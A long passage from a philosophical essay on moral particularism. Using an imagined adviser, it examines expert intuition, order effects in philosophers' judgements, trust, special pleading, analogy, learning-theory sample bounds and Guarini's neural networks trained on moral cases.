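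However, the two records would be equally impressive only if the friend had chosen the rule before looking at the cases. Someone can write a rule to fit any twenty verdicts by adding enough clauses, whereas Berta had to judge each case when it was new. This is why Goldberg tried his formulas on new cases. If the rule and Berta disagree about the twenty-first case, the friend can't tell from their twenty agreements which to believe.

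Zamzow's objection also does not count against the claim that no principles explain why acts are right. A formula can predict which patients are psychotic without explaining why they are. Its success supports using rules as guides, and a particularist who denies that there are moral standards could consistently accept such guides, though McKeever and Ridge know of no one who holds this position. Dancy comes close to rejecting it in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, where he calls moral principles "crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. The research on clinicians is a reason to doubt this, since experienced clinicians still needed such help.

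Still, skilled people sometimes notice things before anyone has a rule for them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but researchers identified the signs they were using by asking them about particular incidents. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a rule that physicians had learned from adults would have been wrong for these infants. The researchers then used these findings to train new nurses. As holists would expect, a sign can reverse its meaning from one group of patients to another, but people can still write the pattern down and teach it. If Berta is like these nurses, the friend should ask her now and hope that someone works out a better rule later.

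### When experience produces skill

Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied its successes, especially among commanders of firefighting companies. These commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but they settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to be a reliable guide, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

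A regular environment can still be uncertain. A poker player can make the best possible bet and lose, but good bets make money over many hands. Kahneman and Klein think medicine and firefighting are fairly regular, while the future prices of individual shares and long-term political events are close to unpredictable. Someone who has made twenty correct forecasts about share prices has therefore probably been lucky.

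Few particularists believe that moral reasons change direction without any pattern. If they did, moral life would be like the stock market, and nobody could become good at judging it. Particularists can say that harm, deception and broken promises usually matter in the situations people meet, and that the exceptions tend to come with recognisable signs. People can learn from that much regularity, as the nurses learned signs that hold for newborns but not for adults.

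The second condition is harder to meet. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that people become experts through experience only if it gives them immediate and accurate feedback. Moral life provides some feedback of this kind. Anyone who makes a tactless joke may see at once that it has hurt someone, and an apology that makes things worse usually does so quickly. But if Berta advises her friend to break a confidence, the results may take years to appear. She will never see what would have happened if the friend had kept quiet, and people who regret taking her advice may stop asking for it. Even good results would not prove that her advice was right.

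So we should expect moral skill to be uneven. Berta has probably had good feedback about tact, apologies and everyday loyalties, but very little about rare, irreversible decisions. This is a reason to be cautious about her verdict on a serious secret even if all twenty of her earlier verdicts were correct, unless several of them concerned equally serious matters.

The friend can't tell from Berta's confidence which kind of problem this is. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each one and could predict how they would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt no less sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. Berta may likewise feel that she simply sees what the friend should do, but people with no skill can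 feel the same. Her confidence is informative only if she has been right more often when she felt sure.

### How steady philosophers' verdicts are

Moral philosophers spend years thinking about difficult cases but get almost no feedback of this kind. We can't easily test whether their verdicts are correct, but we can test whether irrelevant factors change them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented imagined cases in different orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. In one case, Switch, someone saves five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a track where it kills one. In another, Push, someone saves the five by pushing one person into the trolley's path.

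The order affected all three groups to a similar extent. Philosophers who saw Switch first were less likely to rate the two actions as equally good or bad (54 per cent did) than those who saw Push first. Presumably people who have just condemned pushing find it harder to approve of diverting the trolley. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar effects with cases about acts and omissions and about moral luck, though not on every measure. The effects were at least as large among philosophers with doctorates who described themselves as competent or specialised in ethics as among other people.

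Schwitzgebel and Cushman later asked the philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. Of those who had seen Switch first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, and those who had seen Push first were less likely to. Everyone had read both cases by then, which counts against the defence that the first case draws attention to something relevant in the second. The philosophers seem to have adjusted the principle to fit verdicts that the order had influenced. This is uncomfortable for generalists, who hope that principles will correct unsteady judgements.

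In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited hundreds of people with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group of other academics. They varied the order of the cases and, this time, also the wording of a choice between two public health programmes, describing the same results either as lives saved or as deaths. Both the order and the wording influenced the philosophers no less than the other academics. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effects. Neither did familiarity with the puzzles or already having a stable opinion about them.

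Before these experiments, many philosophers relied on the expertise defence. They argued that most of the evidence of unsteady judgement came from people with no philosophical training, so it did not show that trained philosophers had the same weakness. Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Intuitions: Are Philosophers Experts?*, point out that the defence needs philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better. Their experiments suggest that philosophers' intuitions sometimes differ, but not that they are more reliable. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* discusses a later comparison of ethicists with laypeople on five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases the ethicists had a slight advantage. The evidence doesn't rule out a benefit from training, but any benefit looks small.

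Order effects put a lower limit on how often people are wrong. Suppose the order of presentation changes the answer that one person in five gives to a yes-or-no question. Each of those people is wrong in one of the two orders, so if both orders are equally common, at least one answer in ten is wrong, whichever answer is correct.

Berta is not a professional philosopher, and her friends' problems are not much like trolley cases. She can ask questions, she knows some of the people, and she sometimes hears what happened next. These differences might make her more consistent than the philosophers, but it would be better to check. A friend could describe two similar secrets to her and, some months later, describe them again with different names and in the opposite order. If she changes her mind without being able to point to something new, the friend will know that at least one of her verdicts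 was wrong, though not which one. If she doesn't change her mind, her verdicts could still be wrong.

### Whether people can rely on a particularist

Someone who asks for moral advice wants it to be correct and doesn't need to be able to predict it. An adviser whose every answer they could predict would be no help. But we often need to predict how other people will act, and Hooker (2000) argues in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad* that particularists are much harder to predict.

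Hooker imagines that you and Patty are farmers who will each go bankrupt without the other's help. Patty asks you to help with her harvest now and promises to help with yours next month. You can't force her to keep her promise, and breaking it won't harm her enough to matter. All you know about her is that she is strongly committed to morality and is a consistent particularist. She may later think that her promise gives her no reason to help you, and since she thinks any fact can matter morally, you can't tell which fact might lead her to think so.

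Gerry offers you the same deal. Like Ross, he thinks a promise always gives him a reason to keep it, unless the promise was immoral or someone obtained it by coercion or deception. He would still break it to save the life or limb of someone close to him. You can't be sure who counts as close or how great the danger would have to be, though a one-in-a-million risk is too small and a one-in-two risk is plainly enough. But he would not break it to spend the week working for Oxfam, or for many other reasons. Hooker concludes that you should make the deal with Gerry.

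Hooker does not assume that Patty will make more moral mistakes. He thinks that someone who falsely believed that promises should never be broken would be more trustworthy than Gerry. He claims that if particularism and Ross's view are otherwise equally plausible, we should prefer the one that allows strangers to trust each other.

Dancy replies that people can judge how to behave case by case and still be predictable. You might predict what Patty will do by asking what she ought to do. She has promised to come, you have worked for a week relying on that promise, and you will be ruined if she stays at home. If she has decent judgement, she will see that she has to come. This method works well when the answer is clear to both of you, but badly when you disagree about what is right or can't tell. In those cases, it would help to know that she gives some weight to every promise.

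The example also makes Patty look riskier than she is. You will go bankrupt without help, so by trusting her you risk only some days' work for a chance of saving the farm. If Gerry weren't available, even moderate confidence in her would justify the deal. Hooker also has to stipulate that you know nothing about her past behaviour. He says that some of his best friends think of themselves as particularists and that he would certainly trust their promises, because experience has taught him that they are trustworthy. He suspects that such people may be following Ross's principles without realising it. That may be true, but Hooker, like Berta's friend, trusts people because of their record and doesn't need to settle what explains it.

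The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for Hooker's side too. Generalists often answer the charge of rigidity by saying that principles can include exceptions and that people need judgement to apply them. But the more exceptions and judgement they allow, the less predictable a person of principle becomes. To win the argument about trust, they have to show that flexible principles combined with judgement make people more predictable than judgement alone does. Neither side has produced the evidence needed to settle this.

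Hooker's argument also bears on the friend's decision. The person who confided the secret relied on the friend's silence, and other people will be less willing to confide in someone who decides each time whether a promise still counts. A good adviser would take this into account, so if Berta never mentions it, she has overlooked a drawback of her advice, whichever theory is true.

### Judging in one's own favour

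Someone who wants to reveal a secret can usually find a reason to make an exception. Philosophers call this special pleading when people exempt themselves from what they would require of others. People who do this usually believe they are being impartial. Dancy distinguishes special pleading from backsliding, in which people do what they admit is wrong.

McKeever and Ridge think that principles help prevent special pleading. We can adopt a principle long before we have anything to gain by breaking it, when it is easier to be fair. If we also state it publicly, adding a convenient exception later may come to represent a lack of commitment to morality in general. They compare this with New Year's resolutions. The psychologist George Ainslie found evidence that public resolutions can help people stop smoking, because they stop thinking of the next cigarette as making no difference.

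Dancy answers that the remedy for bad judgement is better judgement. He says we should look again, as hard as we can, at the reasons in the case and ask whether we are really so different from other people. He admits that this can fail, but adds that appealing to principles can fail too. Generalists think the advice is unrealistic, because the bias that distorted the first look will probably distort the second.

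Reconsidering a case corrects random errors better than it corrects bias. If Berta's only fault is that she lapses at random one time in ten, and she judges the same case afresh on three different days, at least two of her three answers will match her considered view about 97 per cent of the time. But if she is biased because she wants to hear the secret herself, she may be just as biased on all three days. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study supports the generalists, since participants who had time to reconsider were no less biased. This evidence is only indirect, because the delay was part of a single questionnaire and the participants had nothing to gain from either answer.

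Their first study should worry generalists, since the philosophers changed the principle to suit their verdicts. People with something to gain would presumably find this even easier. A principle is therefore a good safeguard only if we choose it before the case arises and don't revise it while we are deciding the case. But McNaughton thinks that relying on principles encourages people to force a complicated situation into familiar categories, and calls the resulting inflexibility a "serious vice". For example, a person who has publicly sworn never to break a confidence may keep quiet when someone is in danger.

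People may not judge better when they put their own point of view aside. In her doctoral dissertation, *Moral Decision Making* (2013), Zamzow argues that taking a first-person perspective may help us judge what we ought to do. For example, someone who imagines breaking a confidence may notice things that an outsider would miss, such as having to face the person who confided in them.

The friend can also ask someone else, a safeguard that requires neither a principle nor unusual honesty. But special pleading can affect this too, because the friend chooses whom to ask, how to describe the case and whether to ask again if the answer is unwelcome. It would help to decide in advance to consult only Berta, and to give her the facts without revealing who is asking. If she would tell a stranger to keep the secret, the friend should probably keep it too.

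## Reasoning from old cases to new ones without a general rule

Berta presumably learned good moral judgement from cases, such as secrets she should have told, apologies that went badly, and quarrels she watched other people settle. Generalists can easily say that she learned principles from them. Holists have a harder time saying what she learned, because if a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in the next, it may seem that we can't learn anything about a new case from an old one.

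Dancy took this problem seriously as early as 1985, when he discussed an argument about the Elgin Marbles, the ancient sculptures that Britain holds and Greece wants back. In the argument, a trustee lets a collector remove part of an orphan's estate for too small a payment, which the trustee pockets. When the orphan grows up and asks for the property, the collector seems to have some moral obligation to return it, whatever the law says. By analogy, perhaps Britain should return the Marbles. Dancy thinks this is a reasonable way to argue, and that a moral philosophy that can't make sense of it is at fault.

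Nate Jackson's *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) explains why Dancy doesn't think the story works by revealing a principle. The story is only a sketch, and the real case has many other features that might change how the shared ones count. We could be sure the two cases have the same answer only if we knew the real one had the same relevant features and no others. But then we would already understand the real case and wouldn't need the story.

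Dancy thinks we can draw a principle from a case only in the sense of "a reminder of the sort of importance that a property can have". An experienced person has a checklist of such reminders to help her avoid overlooking anything, but it doesn't determine the verdict, unlike the checklist that McKeever and Ridge attribute to the wise. Similarly, an experienced mechanic knows what to look for in an engine but still has to find out what is wrong with a particular one.

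On a thoroughgoing holism, almost anything can matter, even the colour of someone's shoelaces if it is a signal to an accomplice. A list of reminders of everything that can matter would be too long to direct anyone's attention. Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the stronger claim that past cases show us "not how things must be here, but how they might very well be". This is closer to what the mechanic knows, since some faults are common and others are rare. But a judge who knows what might very well matter has learned something about how often it matters and in what circumstances, which is general knowledge even if it isn't a principle.

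Dancy also considers what we should require of someone who judges two similar cases differently. A generalist might demand a principle that distinguishes them, while a particularist might demand only a reason for the different verdict. Others would require only that there be some relevant difference, whether or not anyone knows what it is. On this last view, Berta's past verdicts would hardly constrain her, because she could always suppose that there was a difference. Particularists who want experience to guide judgement should ask for at least a reason.

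### What a story can change

Jackson thinks reminders don't explain everything we learn from cases. In his main example, from the Bible, King David has slept with Bathsheba and arranged for her husband, Uriah, to die in battle. The prophet Nathan tells David about a rich man with many flocks who fed a guest by taking a poor man's only lamb, which the poor man loved like a daughter. David angrily demands punishment for the rich man. Nathan replies, "You are the man!", and David repents. Jackson argues that the story changed how David put the facts together, rather than reminding him of any he had missed. David must have known that he was powerful and Uriah was vulnerable, because his plan depended on it.

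Another of Jackson's examples comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who remembered Steerforth, the hero's charming friend in *David Copperfield*, as morally worthless. When she reread the novel, she came to love him as the hero does, though she hadn't overlooked any facts the first time. Jackson describes what happened using a distinction from another philosopher, Cora Diamond. Some imaginary cases are like well-posed problems, which have a definite answer given what we already accept, while others are explorations that can lead us to question what we had taken for granted.

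Jackson explains how explorations work by drawing on John Dewey, who thought that a work of art challenges its audience to organise their own experience in a similar way. Jackson imagines a twelve-year-old who thinks of his grandfather's cancer as a battle, so that the decision to stop chemotherapy looks like surrender. The boy's parents tell him stories about people who faced death bravely, in which death is an uncertain moment on a journey and not an enemy. He may then see his grandfather as brave. He does so by trying out a different description and considering whether it fits, not by inferring that stopping treatment must be brave here because it was brave in a story.

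This kind of learning is consistent with holism, and good advisers probably often encourage it. Berta might ask her friend to imagine being the person the secret is harming, and keeping quiet may then no longer look like loyalty. However, Dancy could reply that David knew Uriah was weak but had not recognised this as a reason against wronging him, and that the story reminded him that it was one. A new description can also be worse than the old one. Steerforth seduces a young woman and abandons her, so a reader who has come to love him may judge him less accurately than before. Jackson says we can test rival descriptions to see which is stronger, but a self-serving story can make very good sense of the facts.

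### Why some cases are more alike than others

Nathan had to choose a story that resembled what David had done. A story about a rich man who neglected his own sheep would not have worked. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) doubts that Dancy's particularism can explain such judgements of resemblance. An argument from one case to another is usually stronger the more alike the cases are, so we need to know what makes them more or less alike.

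We can't tell whether two cases are morally alike by counting the features they share, because any two cases share infinitely many. In both, for example, the person who has to decide is not identical to one fish, to two fish, to three fish, and so on. A similar argument shows that they also have infinitely many differences. We have to limit the comparison to relevant features, and Guarini thinks we can use contributory principles to identify them. If causing harm always counts against an action, for example, we can compare any two cases by how much harm is at stake. He adds that these principles must be short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously, since otherwise we couldn't use them to explain to one another why two cases are alike.

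Guarini also uses one of Dancy's distinctions against him. Two killings of blameless people may be more alike than either is to the killing of someone who is to blame for something. Guarini suggests that killing counts against an action in all these cases, and that the victim's blamelessness is an intensifier, which makes the killing count more heavily against the action. This would explain why all the killings are alike and why some are more alike than others.

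A particularist can answer that we often know which things are more alike without any method for deciding which similarities matter most, as when we compare two houses with two blocks of flats. But this doesn't explain how likeness can come in degrees. To say that the friend's problem is more like Ann's than like Ben's, we have to compare it with both in the same respects, such as how serious the harm is and who already knows the secret. A particularist can accept this and still deny that the same respects matter in every other comparison. The number of stairs may matter when we compare houses for someone with a bad knee, but not for a painter. Berta would then have to judge each time which respects matter, and she may be better at this with some kinds of problem than with others.

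Alhambra (2023), in *A Particularist Approach to Arguments by Analogy*, denies that such arguments need a universal principle that covers both cases and guarantees the conclusion. He draws on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's distinction between similarity and analogy, and sees an analogy as a parallel between the ways reasons support conclusions. Nathan's story fits this account well. Bathsheba was not much like a lamb, but the rich man's wealth made his theft worse much as David's power made his conduct worse. Alhambra's account is a good reply to anyone who demands a covering principle, but Guarini demands only some general limits on what is relevant. He finds the claim that we need principles to settle whole cases much more contentious. Alhambra's view doesn't remove the need for limits, since any two stories have countless trivial parallels as well as important ones.

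### Going straight to the new cases

The idea that we can reason from case to case without a general rule is much older than particularism. Thagard (2009), in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, finds it in John Stuart Mill and Bertrand Russell. Russell considered how we know that Socrates is mortal if we have observed only that many other people have died. He thought it better to argue directly from those deaths to Socrates' mortality than to conclude first that all men are mortal and then deduce that Socrates is. Socrates might be mortal even if somebody else were not, so the conclusion about him is more probable than the generalisation. Similarly, a promise is more likely to matter in the friend's case than in every case.

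Russell's argument supports reasoning directly from old cases to new ones, but it doesn't establish how reliable that reasoning is. The philosopher Gilbert Harman looked for an answer in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well various methods learn from examples. In *Moral particularism and transduction*, Harman (2005) argues that we can reasonably accept a specific moral judgement without first accepting an exceptionless principle, even a tacit one that no one could put into words. He bases this on results in learning theory showing that transduction, inference directly from known cases to particular new ones, can be more effective than generalising first.

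Ordinary induction has three steps:

1. Collect old cases together with the right answers.
2. Choose a general rule that fits them.
3. Apply the rule to new cases as they come up.

Transduction replaces the last two:

1. Collect old cases together with the right answers.
2. Note the features of the new cases that have come up, without knowing their answers.
3. Use the old and new cases together to give answers for those new cases only.

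Suppose we score secrets from 1 to 10 by how much harm it would do to keep them. We know it was right to keep a secret that scored 1 and right to tell one that scored 10. Five new cases score from 4 to 8. An inductive learner might adopt the rule of telling any secret that scores above the midpoint, 5.5. A transductive learner might instead look at all seven cases and divide them at the widest gap, which is between 1 and 4.

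| Harm score | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What we know | keep | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | tell |
| Induction, dividing at the midpoint | keep | keep | keep | tell | tell | tell | tell |
| Transduction, dividing at the widest gap | keep | tell | tell | tell | tell | tell | tell |

The two methods differ on the cases that score 4 and 5, although both learners started with the same two answers. The transductive learner also used the fact that the five new cases had come up together. If the case that scores 5 had come up alone, the widest gap would have been between 5 and 10, and the transductive learner would have answered "keep the secret".

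Other people's secrets might be evidence about whether it is right to tell this one, even though they can't make it right. If secrets fall into two natural groups, trivial and serious, the new cases help us see where one group ends and the other begins. If harm instead increases gradually from one secret to the next, the widest gap between cases may only reflect who happened to ask for advice that week, in which case transduction will mislead us. The method therefore depends on the assumption that cases of different kinds lie far apart.

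Harman admits that whether people ever reason this way is a difficult empirical question. In *Precis of “Reliable Reasoning”*, a summary of their 2007 book on learning theory, Harman and Kulkarni (2009) suggest that transduction could explain some experimental results that psychologists have interpreted as inconsistency or irrationality. Someone who changes her answer to a question after seeing other cases may be treating those cases as evidence. This might excuse some of the order effects among philosophers, though not the effect on their opinion of the doctrine of double effect, which they gave after seeing all the cases.

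### Whether this really does without rules

Thagard separates two ideas in transduction. The first, going from case to case without a rule, is familiar to psychologists and philosophers. On exemplar theories of concepts, for instance, people remember particular dogs and compare new animals with them. The second, using information about which new cases have come up, is novel, but Thagard knows of no psychological theory of concept learning that includes it and no experimental evidence that people can do it.

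Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, question whether the more familiar idea of comparing cases really does without rules. One method is to find the old cases that most resemble the new one and give the same answer. Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, illustrates this "nearest-neighbour" method with a newly discovered variant of a bacterium. We could predict how well it will survive by averaging the survival of the known variants most like it. A science that worked only in this way would have no laws, just an enormous bank of data. But as Harman and Kulkarni point out, once we have settled on the old cases and a measure of resemblance, the method gives a definite answer for every possible new case, and in that sense it is a rule.

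If they are right, Berta follows a rule even if she only compares new problems with ones she remembers. This need not trouble most particularists, because such a rule doesn't explain why any action is right and, since it includes every case she remembers, is far too long to state. But it undermines the claim that reasoning from cases is free of rules in every sense. Even the transductive learner in the example followed a general instruction to divide the cases at the widest gap, though that instruction was about how to draw conclusions, not how to treat people.

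In *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, the statistician Glenn Shafer (2009) describes another way in which rules can become less important. In on-line prediction, a learner predicts the answer to one case, finds out the right answer, revises the rule, and then predicts the next. Since she uses each rule only once, Shafer asks whether it is still a rule. Harman and Kulkarni reply that this isn't what they mean by transduction, in which we learn that new cases have come up but not their right answers. The difference matters for moral learning because Berta often can't find out for certain whether her advice was right, so she may get too few answers to learn from in Shafer's way. Transduction needs right answers only for the old cases, though it can't correct those answers if they were wrong.

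Thagard also objects that we want to understand things as well as predict them. Someone who has seen many drunks can recognise another by his staggering, but only a generalisation, such as "alcohol impairs control of movement", explains why he staggers. Knowing the generalisation may also make us more reliable in unusual cases, because if a staggering man hasn't been drinking, we will think to ask whether he is ill. Harman and Kulkarni accept that learning theory is only part of a theory of inductive reasoning. They add that learning theory doesn't have to treat all errors as equally bad, which is useful in ethics, where wrongly revealing a secret may do more or less damage than wrongly keeping one.

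### How much a learner has to rule out

Induction and transduction both work only if the learner disregards some possible patterns. In Strevens's example, we assume only that all the points on a graph lie on a straight line. After seeing one point, we can't predict the next, because we can draw a line through the first point and almost any other. A second point determines the line. If we allowed every possible curve, no number of points would limit where the next one could be.

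Learning theory makes this more precise. Suppose that a learner considers a finite set of patterns, H, that one of them is correct, and that she adopts a pattern that fits all her examples. We want to know how many examples she needs before the pattern she adopts is probably a good one. Call a pattern bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that a bad pattern fits one randomly chosen example is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it fits m independent examples is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If there are |H| patterns altogether, the chance that any bad one fits all the examples is less than |H|e^(−εm). This chance is no more than δ if

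m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Suppose that Berta notices ten yes-or-no features of a secret, such as whether keeping it will hurt someone and whether anyone else could prevent the harm. We want 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) that she will be wrong in less than 10 per cent of cases (ε = 0.1). Perhaps telling is right only when certain features are present and certain others are absent, a pattern logicians call a conjunction. Each feature may have to be present, have to be absent, or not matter, so there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible patterns. In that case 140 examples are enough, and an adult could plausibly have met that many moral problems.

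If any pattern might be correct, there are 2^1024 possible patterns, because ten yes-or-no features allow 2^10, or 1,024, distinct cases, and each could have either answer. Berta would then need 7,128 examples according to the formula, about seven times the number of distinct cases. The formula is cautious, so fewer might be enough, but they would help her only by showing her nearly every case. For any case she hadn't yet seen, exactly half of the patterns that fitted her experience would give the answer "tell" and half would give "keep", so she could memorise answers but not learn to judge new cases.

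Holism by itself doesn't create this problem. Suppose one of the ten features, such as whether the friend was tricked into promising secrecy, can change how all the others count. One conjunction of the other nine features determines the answer when that feature is present, and another does when it is absent. A feature that supports telling in one situation can then support silence in the other. Even if Berta doesn't know which of the ten features changes how the others count, there are at most 10 × 3^18 patterns to consider, and 251 examples are enough.

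| What Berta takes to be possible | Number of patterns | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| A conjunction of ten features | 59,049 | 140 |
| One of ten features reverses or changes how the others count | At most 3.9 billion | 251 |
| A conjunction of a hundred features | 3^100 | 1,129 |
| A conjunction that uses at most three of a thousand features | About 1.3 billion | 241 |
| Any pattern of ten features | 2^1024 | 7,128 |

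As the table shows, Berta can also cope with a very large number of features if only a few of them matter at once. She can't cope with a morality in which any combination of features might have any significance, regardless of what other combinations signify. A particularist who believed in such a morality would find it very hard to explain how anyone learns to judge new cases.

The formula doesn't apply when there are infinitely many patterns, but Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a measure that does. Their VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which a set of patterns can fit every possible combination of answers. For example, suppose we should tell any secret that is above some level of harm. There are infinitely many possible levels, but the VC dimension is only 1, because we would never tell the less harmful of two secrets and keep the more harmful one, whatever the level.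 Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008), in a review of *Reliable Reasoning*, explain that if the VC dimension is finite, we can calculate how many examples will probably bring the learner close to the best pattern in the set, but that no such number exists if it is infinite.

Some methods, including certain nearest-neighbour ones, approach the best possible accuracy in the long run without any such limit. But no one can say in advance how long that will take. Strevens compares this with telling an airline passenger that our theory of aerodynamics came from a method that will eventually reach the truth. The passenger would get little comfort from that, and neither would the friend from hearing that Berta's judgement will eventually be excellent, because the friend has to decide about the secret now.

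Shafer thinks mathematical guarantees of this kind require such "cosmic sample sizes" that they explain little about why learning programs succeed in practice. He gives more credit to the choice of features, and Harman and Kulkarni agree that choosing them is more an art than a science. In the example, someone had already reduced the friend's problem to ten yes-or-no questions. Particularists may reasonably say that this was the hard part, and that Berta's skill lies largely in noticing what to ask.

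The friend needs far fewer examples than Berta did, because the friend only has to test Berta, while she had to find a good pattern among many. With one candidate, ln|H| is zero, and twenty correct verdicts are enough for 95 per cent confidence that she is wrong less than 15 per cent of the time. An adviser who was wrong more often than that would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting all twenty right.

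### Whether old and new cases come from the same source

This calculation assumes that Berta's twenty cases and the new one are independent draws from the same source. Shafer traces doubts about this assumption to 1703, when Jacob Bernoulli told Leibniz how to use records of past deaths to estimate the chance that a young person will outlive an old one. Leibniz replied that new diseases might appear, so past deaths set no limits on future ones. Moral problems change too. Someone who learned about secrets when gossip travelled by word of mouth may misjudge a secret that anyone can photograph and post online. Harman and Kulkarni accept that conditions change, but say the basic theory works well enough if the change is slow.

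Shafer suggests that learners can also do well when the mix of cases changes, as long as the relation between the features they use and the right answer stays fairly stable. Supervenience guarantees a stable relation if the features include everything about the case. But Berta hears only a short description, and on a holistic view the features she hears may count differently because of something she hasn't heard. Generalists, if they are right, have an advantage here, because a promise that always counts in favour of keeping a secret does so among strangers as well as friends. Particularists have to hope that the circumstances that reverse a reason don't suddenly become common, or that Berta will notice when they do.

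Even a stable relation doesn't protect the friend from every change in the mix of cases. An adviser who is wrong in 10 per cent of cases could be wrong in every case of a kind that makes up 5 per cent of the total. If those are the cases about parents, a friend who asks what to do about a father's secret will get bad advice despite the adviser's excellent general record.

Acting on a pattern can also change it. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson point out that nicotine-stained clothes are a good predictor of lung cancer, but that a government laundry policy would not prevent it. Berta's advice could similarly change how people use the descriptions she relies on. If people learn that she usually approves of revealing a secret when someone calls the harm serious, those who want her approval will start calling every harm serious, and she will no longer learn much from the word.

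It may not even be clear which source a case comes from. Shafer considers a jury in a trial where the opposing lawyers present quite different series of examples, each claiming that the present case belongs with theirs. He thinks the jurors cannot use machine learning to choose between the series. The friend's problem could belong with secrets among colleagues, promises to people in trouble, or harms that a bystander could prevent, and Berta's record may be better in one series than in another.

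Generalists can fairly claim that Berta could not have learned to judge new cases unless she ignored most of the patterns that would have fitted the old ones. Particularists can fairly reply that she doesn't have to know which patterns she is ignoring, and that the one she has learned need not be a principle anyone could state. On either view, the friend could ask her which earlier cases this one reminds her of. Her experience probably applies if she mentions several that depended on the same conflict between a promise and someone else's safety. If she can't think of any, her twenty successes are much weaker evidence that she will judge this case well.

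## Machines taught ethics from cases and from rules

In 1999, Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without moral rules. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the program gives the right answers to a set of examples, so nobody has to write a moral rule into it. This makes neural networks useful for testing claims about moral learning. Berta can't list all the cases she learned from, but a researcher can choose a network's examples, test it on as many new cases as necessary, and examine what has changed inside it.

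### Killing, letting die and a small network

In 2006 Marcello Guarini, the philosopher who doubted that Dancy could explain how cases resemble one another, followed up the suggestion by training a small network on 22 simple cases. Jack killing Jill counted as permissible in a case where innocent lives are saved, but impermissible in one where he makes a lot of money. Wallach describes the network in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (2007) as relatively good at classifying 38 further cases.

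The network could also pick up patterns that nobody intended. Unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in the training cases, the network might treat men and women differently. A list of verdicts doesn't show that the killer's sex is irrelevant, and a learner has to disregard most of the patterns that fit its examples. Wallach considered it an open question whether more examples would remove such biases.

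Guarini later trained a version of the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. The network processes a case one phrase at a time, keeping a trace of the earlier phrases. The phrases cover two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. The network has 24 hidden units between its input and output, and it should output 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one. It learned faster when Guarini trained it to classify each case as the description unfolded, and some networks could learn only this way.

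Guarini used the network to study an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson suggested that if you may disconnect yourself, then abortion is permissible when a pregnancy results from rape. Some people reply that disconnecting yourself only lets the violinist die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini followed this reply in his training cases, labelling it permissible to let someone die to escape an imposed burden but impermissible to kill someone for the same purpose.

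The network gave the intended verdicts on all the new cases of both kinds. But in the hidden units, a forbidden killing of this kind lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini measured closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out a group is. In one dimension, it is the distance from the group's centre divided by the group's standard deviation. If a point is 6 units from the centres of two groups, its Mahalanobis distance is 2 from a group with a standard deviation of 3 and 6 from a group with a standard deviation of 1.

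According to Guarini, the network counts killing against an action and escape from an imposed burden in its favour. The escape outweighs the killing in the hidden units, but the killing outweighs the escape at the output. He tested the two features separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible. When he replaced the action with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. He concludes that contributory principles describe the network better than a strong holism on which killing-to-escape-a-burden counts only as an indivisible whole.

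This favours generalists, but only modestly. Guarini recognises that Dancy's holism is more moderate than the version he tests. Guarini's principles are also flexible, because they fix whether a feature counts for or against an act but not how much it counts. He suggests that careful planning might make a killing worse in a bank robbery, but less bad in a just war if it keeps the killing under control. Since Guarini supplied the right answers, the regularities in the network may be those in his own verdicts. If he had labelled the cases as a thorough holist would, the network might have organised them differently.

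Guarini thinks moral thought involves more than classifying cases. The 2006 network couldn't produce a reason for a verdict or identify a training case that needed a different answer. People revise their verdicts, sometimes because of an argument like Thomson's, and Guarini thinks they need principles to identify which differences between cases matter. A particularist can reply that we may notice a relevant difference without a principle. But the network couldn't do that either, so it doesn't support Dancy's account of how moral opinions improve.

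### Extracting a principle from agreed cases

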